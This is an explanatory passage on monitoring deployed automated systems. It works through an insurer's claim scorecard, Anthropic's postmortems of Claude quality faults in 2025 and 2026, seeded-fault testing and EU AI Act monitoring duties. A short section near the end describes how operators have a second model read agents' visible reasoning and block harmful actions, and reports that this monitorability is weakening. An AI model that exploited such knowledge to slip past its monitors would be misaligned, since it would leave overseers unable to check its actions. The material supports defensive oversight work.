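### Finding the cause and the affected group

The insurer can check its software by saving 200 old claims with their totals, rerunning them through the live system and comparing the results. The scorecard always gives the same form the same total, so any difference means somebody has changed the program, a setting or the price list. This check can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 100 at random would show up in 200 reruns about 87% of the time, but one that affects one claim in 1,000 would show up only 18% of the time.

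If every total matches, the staff should compare the number, version and share of blank fields of the incoming forms with last week's. They also need a dated log of changes, including those that other departments make. One of the Mayo Clinic's imaging programs stopped receiving scans because staff had changed a description, and testing the program itself would not have revealed that.

To find the affected group, investigators can sort the wrong decisions by heading, region and form version. They can start with "other", which has grown, and 50 checks there should turn up about eight errors. They can then read those claims and work out what they have in common. They should test the explanation on the next day's claims, in case the pattern arose by chance.

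The quickest way to limit the harm is to send every claim under "other" to the handlers. That is 290 claims a day, of which 190 are familiar. One in five of the remaining 1,710 claims is also doubtful, which adds 342. The handlers would then receive 632 claims a day but could decide only 500. Adding a question to the form to separate the new claims from the rest would reduce the load to 480, the same as under the operating domain's first four conditions.

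### Choosing a lasting repair

| Repair | When it suits | How haste does damage |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | The group is easy to recognise and people can decide its cases | The extra work overwhelms the fallback |
| Add a rule | Somebody can state what the system gets wrong | The rule changes decisions on similar cases that were right |
| Retrain | Many relationships have changed and there are enough checked answers | The system learns from too few answers, or from wrong ones |
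| Withdraw the system | The harm is serious and nobody can isolate the cause | Nothing is ready to replace it |

Suppose investigators find that the scorecard pays too many of the new claims, and somebody quickly adds a rule that takes points off every claim under the heading "other". The error rate on the 100 new claims falls from 40% to 10%, which prevents 30 wrong decisions a day. But if the rule also raises the error rate on the 190 familiar claims under that heading from 4% to 20%, it causes about 30 wrong decisions a day there. An audit of only the new claims would show the improvement and miss the added errors.

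Investigators can check only 50 claims a day, so when retraining the scorecard, the insurer may be tempted to label the rest with the scorecard's own past decisions. The new scorecard would then learn the old mistakes, and a test against those labels would count them as correct. Even with correct labels, a retrained model may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so the operator has to repeat the earlier tests and reset the monitor's thresholds.

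It is safer to run a new rule or retrained model alongside the old version on the same claims for a while, acting only on the old version's decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 60 claims a day. Each claim should be either paid or refused, so exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. If the new version is right on 40 of the 60, it makes 20 fewer mistakes a day than the old one. Investigators need to check only those 60 claims to find this out, because the two versions make the same mistakes on the rest.

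Withdrawing the scorecard would leave the insurer with 2,000 claims a day and only enough handlers for 500. Returning to an earlier version is usually far less disruptive, but it helps only if an update introduced the fault. It wouldn't help here, because the earlier scorecard has no line for the new claims either.

### Who decides, and at what limit

The insurer should name the people who can take these steps before it releases the scorecard, and agree on the limits that oblige them to act. If it waits until something goes wrong, a manager with a target for the number of claims settled may be the one who decides whether 5.8% is too high. These are possible limits:

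| Signal | Limit | First action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims under one heading | Up by a quarter on the same month last year | Check 100 claims under it | Head of audit |
| Errors under that heading | 10 or more in 100 checks | Send the heading to handlers | Manager on duty |
| Claims waiting for a handler | 1,000, or two days' work | Apply the agreed rule for the excess | Head of claims |
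| Overall error rate | Audit alarm at the stated tolerance | Narrow, repair or withdraw | Head of claims |

The limit of 10 errors in 100 checks suits this insurer's figures. If the error rate under "other" were still 4%, investigators would find 10 or more errors less than 1% of the time. At the current rate of about 16%, they would do so about 97% of the time. Each person in the last column also needs a deputy, because a storm may hit when that person is off work.

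Many operators seem to lack a plan for acting on an alarm. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. They also wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

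### When the handlers cannot keep up

Suppose the new kind of claim grows to 30% of the insurer's stream, or 600 claims a day. The scorecard alone would then make 296 wrong decisions a day, an error rate of 14.8%. The novelty detector catches 570 of the new claims (95%) and wrongly flags 280 of the 1,400 familiar ones (20%), for a total of 850 flags a day. Even if the handlers set aside the doubtful claims they normally receive, they can decide only 500 a day, so the backlog grows by 350 a day.

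The insurer could hold the excess until a handler is free. After ten days, 3,500 claims would be waiting, which is seven days' work. If the surge then ended and the new claims fell back to 100 a day, the detector would still flag 475 a day. The handlers would have time for only 25 extra claims a day and would need 140 days to clear the backlog.

The alternative is to decide the excess claims without a handler. The table uses an invented figure of 70% for the share of flagged claims that deserve payment. In the first four rows, handlers take claims in order of arrival, so the excess contains about 235 new claims and 115 familiar ones.

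| Treatment of the 350 excess claims | Wrong decisions a day | Added to the backlog each day |
|---|---|---|
| Hold them | None yet | 350 |
| Pay them all | 105 | None |
| Refuse them all | 245 | None |
| Let the scorecard decide | About 100 | None |
| Give handlers the highest novelty scores and let the scorecard decide the rest | About 57 | None |

If the average claim is £200, paying everything costs the insurer £21,000 a day in wrong payments. Refusing everything deprives customers of £49,000 a day that they are owed, and if half the wrongly refused customers appeal, about 120 claims a day come back to the same handlers. But if the insurer pays everything, people may start to make false claims once they learn that it is paying this kind without question.

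The last row does best because handlers spend their time on about 450 new claims and only 50 familiar ones. This assumes the detector's scores still follow the same bell curves. A sensible insurer might combine the options by ranking the flagged claims by novelty. Of the claims that handlers have no time for, it could let the scorecard settle the small ones and hold the large ones. The handlers' decisions on 450 new claims a day would soon give the insurer enough examples to draft a proper rule, although investigators should check some of those decisions first.

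Holding cases is more dangerous where they block one another, as Waymo's stopped cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

### How monitors stop working

A monitor can fail because its reference data is out of date. If the customers change permanently but harmlessly, a fixed reference will cause an alarm every day. Constantly updating the reference, however, can hide a harmful change. Suppose the insurer always compares today's claims with last month's, and nobody responds to the first alarm. A month later, the reference includes the larger share of claims under "other", and the chi-squared result falls from 45 to about 2. The alarm stops, but the error rate is still 5.8%. The insurer should therefore audit its errors before each update and keep the original reference for comparison.

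Goodhart's law also applies to a monitor's own numbers. If the insurer judges a manager by how few claims reach the handlers, the manager can raise the novelty threshold. The stricter threshold described earlier would make the workload figures look much better, but the detector would miss 44 of every 100 new claims instead of five. People who are judged by a monitor's numbers shouldn't control its settings.

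Staff may also learn to ignore alarms. Running 20 tests daily can produce 365 false alarms in a year. If the insurer had one real alarm among them, an employee who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.7% of the time. Training won't change this habit unless the insurer also reduces the false alarms. It should record what each alarm led to, and remove or adjust any test whose alarms have never led to anything useful.

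### The faults that Claude's evaluations missed

Even a company that runs many tests can have a monitor that doesn't measure the fault that occurs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how server faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the company's evaluations missed the decline.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a person's request had gone to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to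 the wrong server.

On 25 August, a wrong setting reached servers running on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code it wrote had obvious syntax errors.

An old workaround had concealed the remaining fault. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished when they set the randomness to zero, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. In late August 2025, they corrected this and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

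But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

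Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its normal safeguards were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. According to the company, the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and it had relied too heavily on noisy scores. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints had no obvious common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

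The routing error would have been hard to find with any average because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude succeeds at 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks normally and at 60% on the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 points, much less than the standard error of about 1.3 points due to chance. An evaluation that bypassed the live routing would show no fall. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and develop more sensitive ones. The company gave the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders can't calculate the total harm.

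Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in spring 2026. This time the changes were in Claude Code and related products rather than in the servers, so the 2025 repairs would not necessarily have caught them.

| Change | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
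| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty search for the likeliest tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The company deliberately reduced the amount of reasoning. In internal tests, results were slightly worse and waits were much shorter, and the company considered this a good tradeoff until users objected. A better monitor of the same scores might not have helped, because the company and its users disagreed about how much a small loss of quality mattered.

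The deletion was a programming error. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept doing so at every later turn. Claude then seemed forgetful and repetitive. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated change to the display had suppressed the error in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

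Before the instruction to write shorter answers was released, weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

Users had noticed the decline before the company confirmed it. Fortune (2026) reported that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Complaints are a biased sample, but they come from real use, which Anthropic's evaluations did not fully reproduce. An operator can track the daily number of complaints like any other input and compare sudden rises with its log of changes.

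### Trying the monitor on known faults

An operator can test a monitor by seeding faults, which means deliberately adding cases the monitor should catch. The insurer could copy old claims with checked answers, alter them to resemble a new kind of claim, and mix them in with incoming claims. It must remove the altered copies before anyone sends a payment and leave them out of its error statistics.

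A few successes are weak evidence of a high catch rate. If the detector catches all 20 seeded claims, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The insurer would need 59 catches in a row to rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence.

Single claims test only the detector. To check the tests that run on whole batches, the insurer could copy one day's claims and replace 5% of them with altered ones, then try 2% and 1% to find the smallest shift that causes an alarm. It should also send some seeded alarms to staff without warning and time how long they take to act, because an alarm that goes off within an hour is of little use if it sits in an inbox for a week.

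Like tests before release, seeded faults include only what somebody has imagined, so it helps to replay real incidents too. The operator feeds the current monitor the records from before and during an old failure, in their original order, and notes when the alarm goes off. The monitor must receive only information that was available at each moment, so the insurer could not give it an investigator's conclusion before the date the investigator reached it.

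Anthropic did a simple version of this after the deletion error, rerunning its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced it. The reviewer found the error with the newer model Claude Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. In response, the company gave the reviewer access to more code. This test covered only one incident, and engineers can easily adjust a monitor until it catches the one failure they replay. An operator with several old incidents should keep some back for a final test.

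### Visible reasoning as a signal

Operators can also monitor the reasoning that language-model agents write out as they work. They commonly have a second model read this text, the agent's actions, or both, and block actions that look harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. Operators who depend on visible reasoning should therefore repeat their seeded tests with each new model and keep separate checks on what the agent does.

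### What practice lacks and what European law requires

Rao and colleagues combined comments from participants in the NIST workshops with a review of 87 papers, and found gaps at almost every stage of monitoring. These include a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools, too few cases with reliable right answers, and difficulty detecting drift. When a system runs across many machines, its records may be scattered and hard to combine. Organisations also struggle to pay for monitoring and to hire people who can do it. Some participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, which leaves other operators with fewer failures to replay.

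These findings cover only the problems that participants raised or papers described, so they don't show how many organisations have each one. They suggest that the difficulty is often practical. The insurer, for example, needs only a few formulas and 50 checked answers a day for its calculations, but it also needs money to pay the investigators.

European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under *Article 72* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks and allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the law's requirements. Where relevant, it must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Each provider must also include a written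 monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

The article sets no error limit and prescribes no statistical test, so a provider has to choose its own. The European Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 instead requires it to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The same amendment delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which providers will have to judge their monitoring data against. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. In insurance, the first group covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a scorecard that settles small claims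 for phones and bicycles would probably fall outside it.

Legal 500 adds that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that significantly redesigns an old credit scorecard in response to an alarm could therefore bring it under rules that might not otherwise apply.
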